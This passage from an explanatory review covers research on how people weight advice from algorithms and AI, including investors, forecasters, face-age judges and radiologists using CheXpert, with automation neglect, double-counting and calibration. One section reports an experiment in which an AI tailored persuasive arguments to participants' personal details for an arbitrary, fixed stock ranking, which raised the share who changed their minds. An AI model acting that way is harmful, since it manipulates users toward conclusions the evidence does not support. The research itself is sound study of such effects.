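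The results for experience with machine learning followed a different pattern from those for local experience. People who had worked with machine learning a few times revised their estimates most, and people with little or no understanding of it revised theirs least, but these differences were not statistically significant.

The experiments described so far gave people a number or a rule, not the kind of AI system that people now consult. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, from September 2026, 240 participants ranked three pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The researchers had fixed the AI's ranking in advance, rotating through all six possible orders regardless of the participant's own ranking. Experienced investors therefore had no reason to start closer to the AI's ranking than beginners did, which avoids the problem in the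 apartment experiment.

Participants who rated themselves advanced or expert moved towards the AI by an average of 0.96 out of a possible 4, and the rest moved 1.40. In the experienced group, 39% changed their ranking, compared with 52% of the others. Neither difference in this exploratory analysis was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Three other differences were significant after correction. The experienced group had higher moral trust in the AI, while the less experienced group felt more influenced by it and gained more confidence in their ranking (8.8 points out of 100, compared with 4.0).

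The more experienced participants made no mistake by moving less, because the task had no correct answer. The AI would have produced equally firm arguments for any other order, so its ranking was no evidence that one stock was better than another. If anything, the less experienced participants were wrong to become so much more confident. Wolczynski and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that experts tend to rely on AI too little and novices too much. Whether a gap between the two groups means that experts rely on advice too little or that novices rely on it too much depends on how good the advice is. By this standard, a layperson in 2016 who moved towards the 12% forecast of sanctions relied on advice too much.

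The researchers also used the conversations to test persuasion. For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to personal details such as age, job and values, without changing the evidence or its recommendation. With tailoring, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% without it. The researchers found no reliable difference in this effect between experienced and inexperienced investors, so experience may offer little protection against tailored arguments, though the groups were small for this comparison.

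### Unmeasured private information

These experiments measure how willing people are to adjust their estimates toward the advice. They don't show whether the experts adjusted by the right amount, because that depends on what the experts knew. None of the experiments gave them useful facts that the advice lacked or checked whether they already had such facts.

Under the planner's formula for the best weight, a weight of advice below 0.3 is right for an expert only if the variance of their private information is more than 2.3 times the variance of their random error. The security professionals had essentially no private information about the photograph, so the right weight for that question was close to 1. Some of them may have had a good deal of private information about the sanctions, so an average weight across all four questions is hard to judge.

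If experts give a first estimate before seeing the advice, researchers can later test whether they had private information. Once the outcomes are known, researchers check whether the first estimates and the advice together predict them better than the advice alone. If so, the experts knew something that the advice didn't reflect, and the best-fitting combination indicates roughly how much weight they should have given their own estimates. Logg and colleagues collected first estimates, but for only three events, which is far too few to fit those weights. A useful test would need first estimates on dozens of questions with known answers.

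## Experiments that give people information the model lacks

A security professional who resisted the 12% forecast of sanctions may have had information the model lacked, or may have been stubborn. Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by creating the private information themselves. They invent the products, write the rule that generates sales, and tell participants a fact that is missing from the model's data. Suppose the rule adds 80 units whenever there is a promotion, and the model, which has no data on promotions, forecasts 400. A participant who knows about the promotion and its usual effect should answer 480, so one who answers 430 has followed the model too closely. If there is no promotion, the right answer is 400, and a participant who answers 430 hasn't followed the model closely enough.

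Researchers can also randomly choose who gets knowledge the model lacks, which is one thing that years in a job may bring. If the people who get it then predict differently from the people who don't, age and seniority can't explain the difference.

### One weight for every product

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, *Management Science*, 2026) reports three experiments on this problem. In the first, held online, people predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. A 2022 draft of the paper describes three groups, which had valuable private information about all, none or some of the products. Only the third group had to distinguish products they knew something useful about from those they didn't, and its members followed the algorithm about equally for both.

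This is constant weighting. People stayed too close to the algorithm on products where their information was valuable and strayed too far from it on products where it wasn't. Balakrishnan and colleagues estimate that the bias raised prediction error by 20–61%. In the half-and-half example, constant weighting raises the planner's mean squared error by 67% (from 40 to 66.7) and its square root by 29%. Unpredictable variation in sales would make both percentages smaller.

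The participants in the mixed group had useful facts but didn't use them selectively, so a veteran who hears about more promotions than a newcomer won't necessarily get the full benefit. The loss depends on how common private information is. In the half-and-half example, a planner who hears about every promotion but gives the software's forecast the same weight in every case gets five-sixths of the possible improvement over the software alone, if that weight is the best one available. Where private information occurs in 1 case in 20, the same planner gets only about a fifth of the possible improvement, because the rest depends on knowing which cases are the exceptions. So in a job where the model rarely lacks anything important, experience would have to teach people to recognise those cases, and better contacts in marketing would help little by themselves.

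### Telling people what the model uses

In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which variables the algorithm used but not how it combined them. This reduced prediction error by 25%, because people became better at judging when and how to depart from the algorithm. According to the 2022 draft, information about the algorithm's training data did not help significantly.

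A list of inputs lets people check what they know against it. Suppose the list for the planner's software includes past sales, season and price, but not promotions. The planner then has a reason to adjust for a promotion but not for a price cut, which the software has already counted. A description of the training data is more likely to affect how much someone trusts the software in general. Knowing that it learned from five years of sales in 200 shops gives the planner no reason to treat one product differently from another. Some facts about the training data would give such a reason, for example that the data end before a competitor opened next door. The effect of describing the training data may therefore depend on which facts people are told.

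The list covers only one kind of model error. It probably wouldn't have warned participants about the odd New York apartments in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, and might have reassured them that the model had taken the extra bathrooms into account.

People who have used one forecasting tool for years may not need the list of inputs. After seeing the software fail to account for several promotions, they could work out that it has no data on promotions. But they learn this by using that particular tool, so even a planner with decades in the industry has to start over when the company changes its software. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave their participants only brief training, so the 25% shows how much knowing the inputs helps a newcomer, but not whether experienced users already know them.

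### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

Ibrahim and colleagues ask people for a private information adjustment, which covers only what people know and the model doesn't. The usual request is for a direct forecast, such as total sales next month. In both cases, the algorithm makes the final prediction and uses the human judgment as one of its inputs.

The planner's notation shows why this helps. The planner's random error, e, has two parts. Let e₁ be the error from misreading the public data and e₂ the error from misjudging the promotion, and assume they are independent. The direct forecast is then

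P + S + e₁ + e₂.

The software already knows P, so it can subtract P to find the adjustment implied by the planner's forecast, which is S + e₁ + e₂. If it asks for the adjustment instead, the planner answers

S + e₂.

The planner never had to estimate P, so the error e₁ is gone. If the planner answers "add 20 pallets for the promotion," misreading the sales graph can't affect that answer.

In the earlier example, var(S) was 400 and the planner's error variance was 100. The next table splits that 100 in different ways and shows the mean squared error for products with private information, assuming the software gives the planner's answer the best weight.

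| Variance of e₁ (public data) | Variance of e₂ (private information) | Error with a direct forecast | Error with an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 80 | 23.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 80 | 44.4 |
| 25 | 75 | 80 | 63.2 |

Ibrahim and colleagues proved that the pattern is general and that random error in using private information reduces the advantage of asking for an adjustment. They found support for their predictions in experiments with students and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

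The third experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues applies a similar idea to people who make the final prediction themselves. The researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's, and to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of their private information. Prediction error fell by 34%. If constant weighting raises error by 20–61%, removing it entirely would lower error by 17–38%. The reductions of 25% and 34% both fall in that range, which suggests that the remedies can remove much of the added error, although the figures come from separate experiments.

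Asking people to adjust a model's prediction doesn't stop them from adjusting it when they have nothing to add. The forecasters Fildes and Goodwin studied were already adjusting a computer's forecasts, and they did so far too often. People who don't know what the model uses may also count the same effect twice, so it makes sense to show them the list of inputs before asking for the adjustment.

Another drawback is that a veteran who sees a real pattern in the public data that the model misses would have no proper place to report it.

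Whether experienced people benefit more than newcomers from being asked for an adjustment depends on which error experience reduces. Suppose a newcomer's e₁ and e₂ each have a variance of 50, so that asking for an adjustment lowers the error by 35.6. If experience halves the variance of e₁, the benefit falls to 18.7, because experienced people read the graph better and gain less from skipping it. If experience halves the variance of e₂ instead, the benefit rises slightly, to 39.6. Experiments on students and online workers can't show which of these happens in a real job.

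### When the model has everything the person has

A person who has no private information should usually rely heavily on a more accurate model. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested people in roughly this position (DGP means data-generating process, here the process that produces the advice). The 377 participants, all US residents, each saw 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that the person pictured was over 21. They then received an AI assistant's judgment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. The AI used only the photograph, so participants had no facts that it lacked, although they might have noticed something in a face that it missed.

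The AI was right for 76.3% of the photographs. Participants were right 61.8% of the time before seeing its advice and 66.2% afterward, if a probability counts as right when it was on the correct side of 50%. They gained less than a third of what they could have gained by always adopting the AI's answer. Even with the advice, 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI.

The AI never gave a number, so the usual formula for the weight of advice doesn't apply. Kovach and colleagues instead fitted several rules for how people revise a probability, each with its own weight on the AI:

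- A distorted version of Bayes' rule multiplies the odds implied by the first estimate by the strength of the AI's evidence, but lets people overweight or underweight either one. The weights were 0.51 for the AI and 0.78 for the first estimate, a ratio of 0.65. Kovach and colleagues call a ratio below 1 automation neglect.
- Under the contraction rule, people move part of the way to a fixed probability that represents the recommendation. After "More likely Over 21", they moved 30% of the way to a probability of 85%. After "More likely Under 21", they moved 23% of the way to 14%.
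- Under inertial updating, people who already agree with the AI don't move, and the others move part of the way to the nearest probability that agrees with it. If that probability is 50%, the estimated weight is 0.56. If the data determine it, the weight is 0.41, and people stop moving once they are above 68% after "Over" or below 41% after "Under".

The following table applies these estimates to people who hear "More likely Over 21". The row for Bayes' rule uses the AI's true accuracy and treats its advice as independent of the person's own judgment.

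| | Weight on the AI | Starts at 2.5% | Starts at 45% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What participants did, on average | | 32% | about 53% | hardly moved |
| Bayes' rule | | 7% | 69% | 98% |
| Distorted Bayes' rule | 0.65 | 10% | 62% | 95% |
| Contraction rule | 0.30 | 27% | 57% | 92% |
| Inertial updating, threshold 50% | 0.56 | 29% | 48% | 95% |
| Inertial updating, estimated threshold | 0.41 | 29% | 54% | 95% |

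For someone who starts at 20%, all four fitted rules predict a final answer between 37% and 40%, even though their weights on AI advice range from 0.30 to 0.65. These weights are therefore hard to compare across studies unless the studies used the same rule.

The table only partly fits automation neglect. People who were unsure moved much less than Bayes' rule implies, but people who were nearly certain that the person was under 21 moved much more. Someone who believed there was a 2.5% chance that the person was 21 or older should have ended at about 7%, not 32%. The disagreement may have made these nearly certain people doubt their first answer. When Kovach and colleagues pooled all participants, the contraction rule and both versions of inertial updating predicted new data better than the distorted Bayes' rule. But the distorted Bayes' rule described 38% of individual participants better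 than inertial updating with an estimated threshold did.

### Confidence without extra information

Kovach and colleagues compared the weight each participant gave the AI under inertial updating with that participant's answers to a survey at the end. The average weight was 0.34. It was 0.028 lower for every additional 10 points of confidence in one's own first estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, and 0.034 higher for every additional 10 points of belief in the AI's accuracy. Someone 30 points more confident than average would therefore give the AI about a quarter less weight than average.

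This supports the view that confidence leads people to give a model less weight even when they have no additional facts to justify doing so. But the survey came after the task, so some people may have reported high confidence because they had just spent 40 minutes sticking to their own answers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) also find that people respond too little to AI, and that this is due more to overestimating their own information than to underestimating the AI.

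The 32 participants who never changed an answer were right 61.1% of the time before the advice, compared with 61.8% for everyone else, so their confidence in their own answers did not reflect greater skill. Kovach and colleagues connect their results with a 2025 study by Caplin and others that used the same task. In that study, AI assistance raised the earnings of less able participants most, but among equally able people the benefit depended on how well they judged their own ability. A radiologist or planner may therefore need to judge their own ability accurately, as well as be skilled, to make good use of a model's prediction.

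About half the participants were told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, that this was better than most humans, and that it used only the image. They also saw how often it was right for people over and under 21. They revised their answers almost exactly as the other participants did. At the end, both groups believed the AI was right about two-thirds of the time, so there was little error for the overall accuracy figure to correct. Saying that the AI used only the image implied that participants had no information it lacked, but this didn't persuade them to follow the AI more closely. Listing a model's inputs may therefore be more useful for showing people where to depart from its predictions than for persuading them to follow it elsewhere. We can't be sure, because the two experiments differ in too many ways and participants in this one received several facts at once.

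Practice didn't measurably improve people's first estimates either, and their response to the AI stayed much the same throughout. Participants never found out anyone's true age, so they could not learn from their mistakes. Kovach and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with feedback about the true answer, the AI's accuracy and the person's own accuracy, to see whether people then learn when to rely on the AI and when to rely on themselves.

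## How radiologists combine an AI reading with their own

Radiologists usually have training for their task and facts that the AI lacks, whereas the people who judged faces for Kovach and colleagues had neither. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how radiologists use an AI's reading of a chest X-ray. Amin and colleagues cite this experiment for double-counting, and Dominiak and colleagues cite it for underweighting. Agarwal and colleagues report both errors and argue that they cancelled the benefit of an AI that was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

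### The experiment

The 227 participants were radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 were on the staff of VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. All the participants read X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. The researchers randomly varied whether they saw only the X-ray or also the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

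The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several conditions and uses only the image, so the X-ray is public information and the clinical history (the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results) is private. The history can help a radiologist interpret a cloudy patch on an X-ray, which may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pneumonia is likely, but without one cancer becomes more likely. Some histories are less useful, and some of the doctors' notes contain only the word "Trauma".

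Radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories: airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the center of the chest.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in three designs:

- In Design 1, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 with each combination of information, and never saw the same patient twice.
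- In Design 2, the 33 VinMec radiologists read 60 patients four times, once with each combination. At least two weeks passed before they saw a patient again, so that they would forget their earlier answer.
- In Design 3, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read the same patients again with it.

Agarwal and colleagues used Designs 2 and 3 to study how radiologists revise their estimates, because these designs can show what a radiologist would have concluded about the same patient without the AI. Design 1 has the most participants but can't show this.

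The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, who read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. The main measure was the gap between a radiologist's probability and this standard. A radiologist who answered 20% had a deviation of 0.2 if the specialists judged the condition absent and 0.8 if they judged it present.

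### What the history and the predictions did

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The AI scored 0.85. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own estimate scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's prediction lacked.

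Seeing the clinical history reduced radiologists' average deviation by 4.0%, from about 0.226 to 0.217. Seeing the AI's predictions increased it by an estimated 0.003, which is well within the margin of error. Yet the radiologists did respond to the AI, as their estimates were 18.3% closer to its predictions when they could see them. Reading with the AI also took about 4% longer.

The average effect combines gains and losses that roughly cancel. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability was below 20%, but less accurate when it was in the middle of the range.

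Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by the radiologist's estimate without the AI. The AI improved the estimates of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened the estimates of those who had been confident that a condition was absent. The worsening is harder to interpret because a radiologist's estimate varies between readings of the same X-ray. Most patients don't have the condition, so an estimate near zero is usually right, and a second reading would tend to be slightly worse even without the AI. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction is the same at every reading.

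Carelessness probably doesn't explain the lack of an average gain. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, and offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference. The participants also didn't generally distrust the tool. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

### The updating model

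To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a distorted version of Bayes' rule, like the one in the face experiment. Evidence multiplies odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds with the AI = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds without the AI).

The last term is the radiologist's own view, which comes from the X-ray and, when available, the clinical history. The AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable its prediction is if the condition is present than if it is absent. A perfect Bayesian sets both b and d to 1. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and automation bias means b is larger than d.

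A radiologist can also use the wrong likelihood ratio. A Bayesian uses one that measures how much the prediction adds to what the radiologist has already learned from the X-ray. A radiologist who instead uses the ratio for someone who hasn't seen the X-ray shows signal dependence neglect. This error is separate from giving the ratio too little weight, and someone can make both.

Because researchers can't observe everything a radiologist notices in an image, Agarwal and colleagues use the same radiologist's estimates without the AI as a substitute. They train a machine-learning model to calculate how often the condition is present given those estimates and the AI's predictions. They compare a version in which radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own with two versions in which radiologists allow for the overlap. The independent version clearly fits best, with b = 0.26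 and d = 0.88.

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 10%, and the AI's prediction is independent evidence that should multiply the odds of disease by 10. The correct combined probability is then 53%. With the estimated weights, the AI's prediction multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and the radiologist's own odds of 1 to 9 move slightly towards even, to about 1 to 7, which gives a final probability of 21%.

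The estimates are stable in some respects. An earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) as revised in November 2025, used a different machine-learning method and estimated weights of 0.26 on the AI and 0.87 on the radiologist's own evidence. But the finding of automation neglect depends heavily on taking the radiologists' probabilities at face value. Agarwal and colleagues also ran the analysis after calibrating the unaided estimates. For example, if the specialists find the condition in only 10% of the cases that a radiologist rates at 20%, calibration replaces the 20% with 10%. The weights then become 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologist's own evidence, so hardly any neglect remains. Some of the apparent underweighting may therefore reflect how radiologists use a probability scale. The evidence for signal dependence neglect is firmer, because the version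 that includes it still fits best after calibration. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

### Counting the same shadow twice

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. The correct odds are now 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The radiologists' recommendations imply that the typical participant treated an unnecessary follow-up as about half as bad as a missed diagnosis. At that ratio, follow-up is worthwhile only above a probability of one third, so the radiologist is right not to recommend it.

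The AI detects the same shadow and nothing else, and it also correctly predicts 25%. This adds no information, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 25%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence multiplies the odds by three again, reaches 50%, and wrongly recommends follow-up. If an unnecessary follow-up has a loss of 1 and a missed diagnosis has a loss of 2, this recommendation raises the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.75.

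A radiologist whose only error is giving the AI too little weight may miss a chance to improve a decision but does no worse than without it, like Whitmeyer's underreacting investor. Their final estimate always falls between their first estimate and the correct one, so if it crosses the threshold for follow-up, the correct estimate must cross it too. If the AI's reading adds information that should raise the estimate from 25% to 57%, for example, a radiologist who gives it a weight of 0.26 reaches only 32% and still doesn't recommend follow-up.

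Agarwal and colleagues prove this for people who give their own evidence full weight. The estimated weight is 0.88, slightly less than full, so a small exception is possible. A radiologist whose own estimate was between 31% and 33% could cross the threshold without any new evidence. That range is too narrow to explain much of the harm.

Underweighting the AI can protect a person who double-counts. In the shadow example, a radiologist who gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence full weight ends at 31% instead of 50%, and still makes the right decision. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the overlap threshold of Amin and colleagues to people who also underweight the AI. At a weight of 0.26, a weak AI can harm someone who double-counts only if they already have more than 87% of its evidence, compared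 with more than half at full weight. Underweighting may be one reason the radiologists' average accuracy stayed the same with the AI instead of falling.

Ignoring the overlap can also move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. The two categories in the experiment were present in about 15% of cases, so a prediction that corresponds to a 25% chance of disease is, on its own, evidence for it. But a radiologist who sees a large, dense shadow would expect the AI to give a much higher probability, so for that radiologist 25% is evidence against the disease and should lower the estimate. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities on average with the AI than without it, although they should have given lower ones according to the Bayesian benchmark.

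Agarwal and colleagues used this idea to divide the cases into three groups. The table shows how the average deviation changed with the AI, how it would have changed for a Bayesian, and what the model with both errors predicts. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Observed | Bayesian | Model with both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.018 |
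| Moves the right way, but may go too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | +0.001 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | +0.023 |

The observed effects, weighted by each group's share, average about +0.002, so there is almost no average gain. A model with automation neglect alone predicts improvement in all three groups, so it can't explain the losses. The model with both errors predicts the right directions but underestimates the effects, especially the improvement in the first group. Part of that improvement may have come from reading the X-ray again, because an unusually bad first reading tends to be followed by a better one.

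Another possible explanation for the wrong-way changes is that radiologists took the AI's probabilities too literally. In Design 1 its predictions averaged about 31%, roughly twice the share of cases in which the specialists found the conditions. A radiologist who took a 40% prediction at face value would raise an estimate that should have stayed the same or fallen, even without double-counting any evidence. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists combine evidence badly or combine it well but misunderstand what the AI's probabilities mean. Explaining double-counting to radiologists would help in the first case, and better-calibrated predictions would help in the second.

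When the AI's probability was near zero, radiologists lowered their estimates and became more accurate. This doesn't fit another possibility Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists only ever raise their estimates, perhaps because they fear being sued for ruling something out.

### Who should read which X-ray

If radiologists use the AI's predictions badly, a hospital might do better to divide the cases between them and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for airspace opacity. The AI's prediction determines whether a case is left to the AI, goes to a radiologist who can't see the prediction, or goes to one who can. A radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing.

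Whether the AI or a radiologist should decide a case depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. When that cost is below about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time costs more than the errors it would prevent. As the cost rises, the share of cases that should go to radiologists grows to 51%, and in most of those the radiologist should work without the AI. If radiologists were perfect Bayesians, they should have the AI's help in all of those cases.

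Few cases should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Radiologists benefit most from the prediction when the AI gives a probability near zero, but in those cases the AI alone is more accurate than a radiologist using it, and showing the prediction doesn't save the radiologist any time. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists are more accurate than it is, but seeing its prediction makes them less accurate. So although the AI outperforms 78% of radiologists overall, many cases should still go to radiologists working without it.

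The policy that minimises diagnostic errors makes fewer errors than radiologists working alone and saves $4.90 worth of their time per patient. The saving could be smaller in practice, because the calculation considers one condition at a time, and a radiologist who has to examine the X-ray for a different condition has already spent most of the time needed to read it. Radiologists might also behave differently under such a system, because if they receive only cases in which the AI was uncertain, they can infer something about its prediction without seeing it.

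A hospital would also have to recalculate the policy whenever radiologists' time became scarcer or its priorities changed. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns from past decisions how people respond to different ways of presenting an AI's output, and can then adapt to such changes without further training. The method performed at least as well as the alternatives it was tested against on records of radiologists working with AI and on two other tasks.

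### Accuracy by whose standard?

All these results depend on the five specialists being right, which medical records often can't confirm. Only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged, for example, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients whose scans already look suspicious. Some conditions also show up in other kinds of tests, and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* scores chest X-ray readings against two blood tests, but most findings can't be checked this way.

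Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with other standards. Some use the specialists' readings differently, and others replace those readings with the average of the readings other participants made without the AI. The last two columns show how providing one kind of information without the other affects deviation.

| Standard | Radiologists less accurate than the AI | Effect of clinical history | Effect of the AI |
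|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | 78% | −0.009 | +0.003 |
| Specialists, clear cases only | 61% | −0.004 | +0.007 |
| Specialists, present if average is above 30% | 78% | −0.011 | −0.001 |
| Other participants, with clinical history | 43% | −0.014 | +0.008 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +0.003 | +0.019 |

The finding that the AI has no clear average benefit is solid, since it holds under every standard. The finding that the AI outperforms the participants is less certain, because it ranks slightly below the middle of the group when the standard is the participants' own collective judgment. That standard may be unfair to the AI, since the participants could share mistakes that the specialists would avoid. But if the AI is only an average reader, the case for letting it decide alone is weaker.

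The benefit of the clinical history also varies with the standard. It is largest when the people who set the standard had seen the history, and it disappears when they had seen only the X-ray. The specialists in the main analysis had seen it, so some of the 4.0% improvement could come from radiologists and specialists agreeing because they read the same note, even if the note didn't make their readings more accurate. A patient's symptoms and laboratory results probably have some diagnostic value, but this experiment can't establish precisely how much.

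### An old tool and a short acquaintance

CheXpert lists probabilities without reasons. Newer systems can help write the report itself, such as the one Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic present in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*. A radiologist who can see which shadow a system is describing may more easily recognise evidence they have already counted. Agarwal and colleagues say that their conclusions may not hold for generative AI.

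The radiologists also had little time to learn the tool's faults. About 60% had used some AI tool in radiology before, and all saw fifty example X-rays with the tool's predictions. But in Design 1 they used it for only 30 patients after that. The VinMec radiologists used it for 120 readings over four sessions, and its effect on their accuracy showed no trend.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may simply have stopped questioning its findings. Patient mortality didn't change, but it is too coarse a measure to show whether individual diagnoses improved.

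### Trained readers without a comparison group

Agarwal and colleagues report that both weights varied between radiologists and that 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. All 227 participants were professionals, so the experiment shows how trained people combine an AI's evidence with their own. Measuring the effect of their training would have required students or other doctors to read the same X-rays.

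The nearest comparison is Kong and colleagues' analysis of online workers who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from a language model. The workers gave the AI's evidence 0.285 of the weight that a Bayesian would, close to the radiologists' 0.26, but the tasks and statistical models differ too much for this similarity to show that training makes no difference. The workers benefited much more from the AI, with their accuracy rising from 61% to 82%. They knew much less than the AI did, and Kong and colleagues estimate that they already had only 7–13% of its evidence. They therefore had little evidence to count twice, and the AI's answer helped them a lot even though they gave it too little weight.

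## Whether experience predicts which clinicians gain from AI

In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing the AI's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, but 48% of them did become more accurate. If experience predicted who gains, a hospital could use its staff records to decide who should use the tool. In 2024, Yu and colleagues studied 140 of the 227 radiologists and found that none of the personal characteristics they tested predicted who gained.

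Yu and colleagues covered all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions. They measured error as the distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, between a radiologist's probability and the average of the specialists' probabilities. A radiologist's gain was how much this error fell with the AI. After adjustment for chance variation, the gains ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points. This range is large enough to matter, because the middle half of the radiologists had errors within 2 points of one another when they worked without the AI.

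In a survey, 136 of the radiologists gave their years of experience (the median was six), whether they specialised in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools before. Yu and colleagues used half of the group to work out how these three facts together best predicted gains, sorted the other half by predicted gain, and then repeated the process with the halves swapped. Radiologists predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points on average, and those predicted to gain less gained 0.09. A perfect sort would have produced one group with an average gain of 0.47 and another with an average loss of 0.36. None of the three facts predicted overall gains by itself. The margin of error on each average was about 0.3 points, so experience could still have a moderate effect that this test missed.

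### Regression to the mean

Accuracy without AI seems a more promising predictor of who gains from it than years of work, because clinicians who make more mistakes have more room to improve. But luck can easily make it look as if less accurate clinicians gain more.

Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled, each with a long-run average error of 10 points, and the AI has no effect on either. On the cases they read without the AI, one averages 8 by good luck and the other averages 12 by bad luck. With the AI, both average 10. The first radiologist's error has risen by 2 points and the second's has fallen by 2, so the AI appears to harm strong readers and help weak ones. This is regression to the mean, in which an unusually good or bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

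If the AI does nothing and luck varies independently between readings, the size of the false relationship is

apparent extra gain per point of unaided error = variance from luck ÷ (variance from skill + variance from luck).

If luck accounts for a quarter of the variance in measured error, each extra point of unaided error will seem to bring an extra gain of 0.25 points.

Yu and colleagues showed this problem in their own data. When they measured unaided error and gain on the same cases, each extra point of error went with 0.357 points of extra gain, a highly significant relationship. When they measured unaided error on some cases and gain on others, the relationship was no longer significant. Splitting the cases this way removes the false relationship because a lucky run on one set doesn't carry over to another.

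The radiologists who were more accurate without the AI were mostly still more accurate with it. When Yu and colleagues sorted them into five groups by their error without the AI, error with the AI rose from 8.0 points in the best group to 14.9 in the worst.

The AI's accuracy predicted changes in radiologists' performance much better than anything about the radiologists did. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, radiologists improved by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, they got worse by 16.8 points. Some of this difference may come from the cases, since an X-ray that the AI misreads may also be hard for a person to read.

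### Knowing how accurate one is

Two equally accurate people may benefit differently from an AI if only one of them knows how often they are wrong. Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested this idea in an online experiment, reported in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024, published in *Management Science* in 2026). The 732 participants judged whether people in 160 photographs were over 21, the same task Kovach and colleagues used. For half of the photographs, 493 randomly chosen participants also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the person was over 21.

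Caplin and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and how often they were right. If two people are both right 60% of the time, the one whose confidence averages 65% (a gap of 5 points) is better calibrated than the one whose confidence averages 85% (a gap of 25). They measured accuracy and calibration on some photographs without the AI, and measured gains from the AI on other photographs, which avoids the false relationship that Yu and colleagues demonstrated.

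The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People gained 2.2 points more if their accuracy was one standard deviation lower at the same level of calibration, and 1.4 points more if their calibration was one standard deviation better at the same level of accuracy. The estimates imply a gain of about 9.7 points for someone whose accuracy is one standard deviation below average and whose calibration is one standard deviation better than average, and about 2.7 points for someone with high accuracy and poor calibration by the same margins.

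About four in five participants were overconfident. Among overconfident people with the same accuracy, being better calibrated means being less confident, so this result agrees with Kovach and colleagues' finding that confident people give the AI less weight. More confident participants did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was right, but less confident participants did relatively worse where it was wrong.

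*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) applied the same measures to all 227 radiologists. In the version of November 15, 2026, a radiologist's reading counts as accurate if it falls on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. By this measure, accuracy rose from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it. The table shows by how many percentage points the gain changed for each standard deviation of higher accuracy or better calibration.

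| Analysis | Higher accuracy | Better calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | −0.339 (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration alone | | −0.009 (p = 0.960) |
| Both together | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | +0.493 (p = 0.026) |
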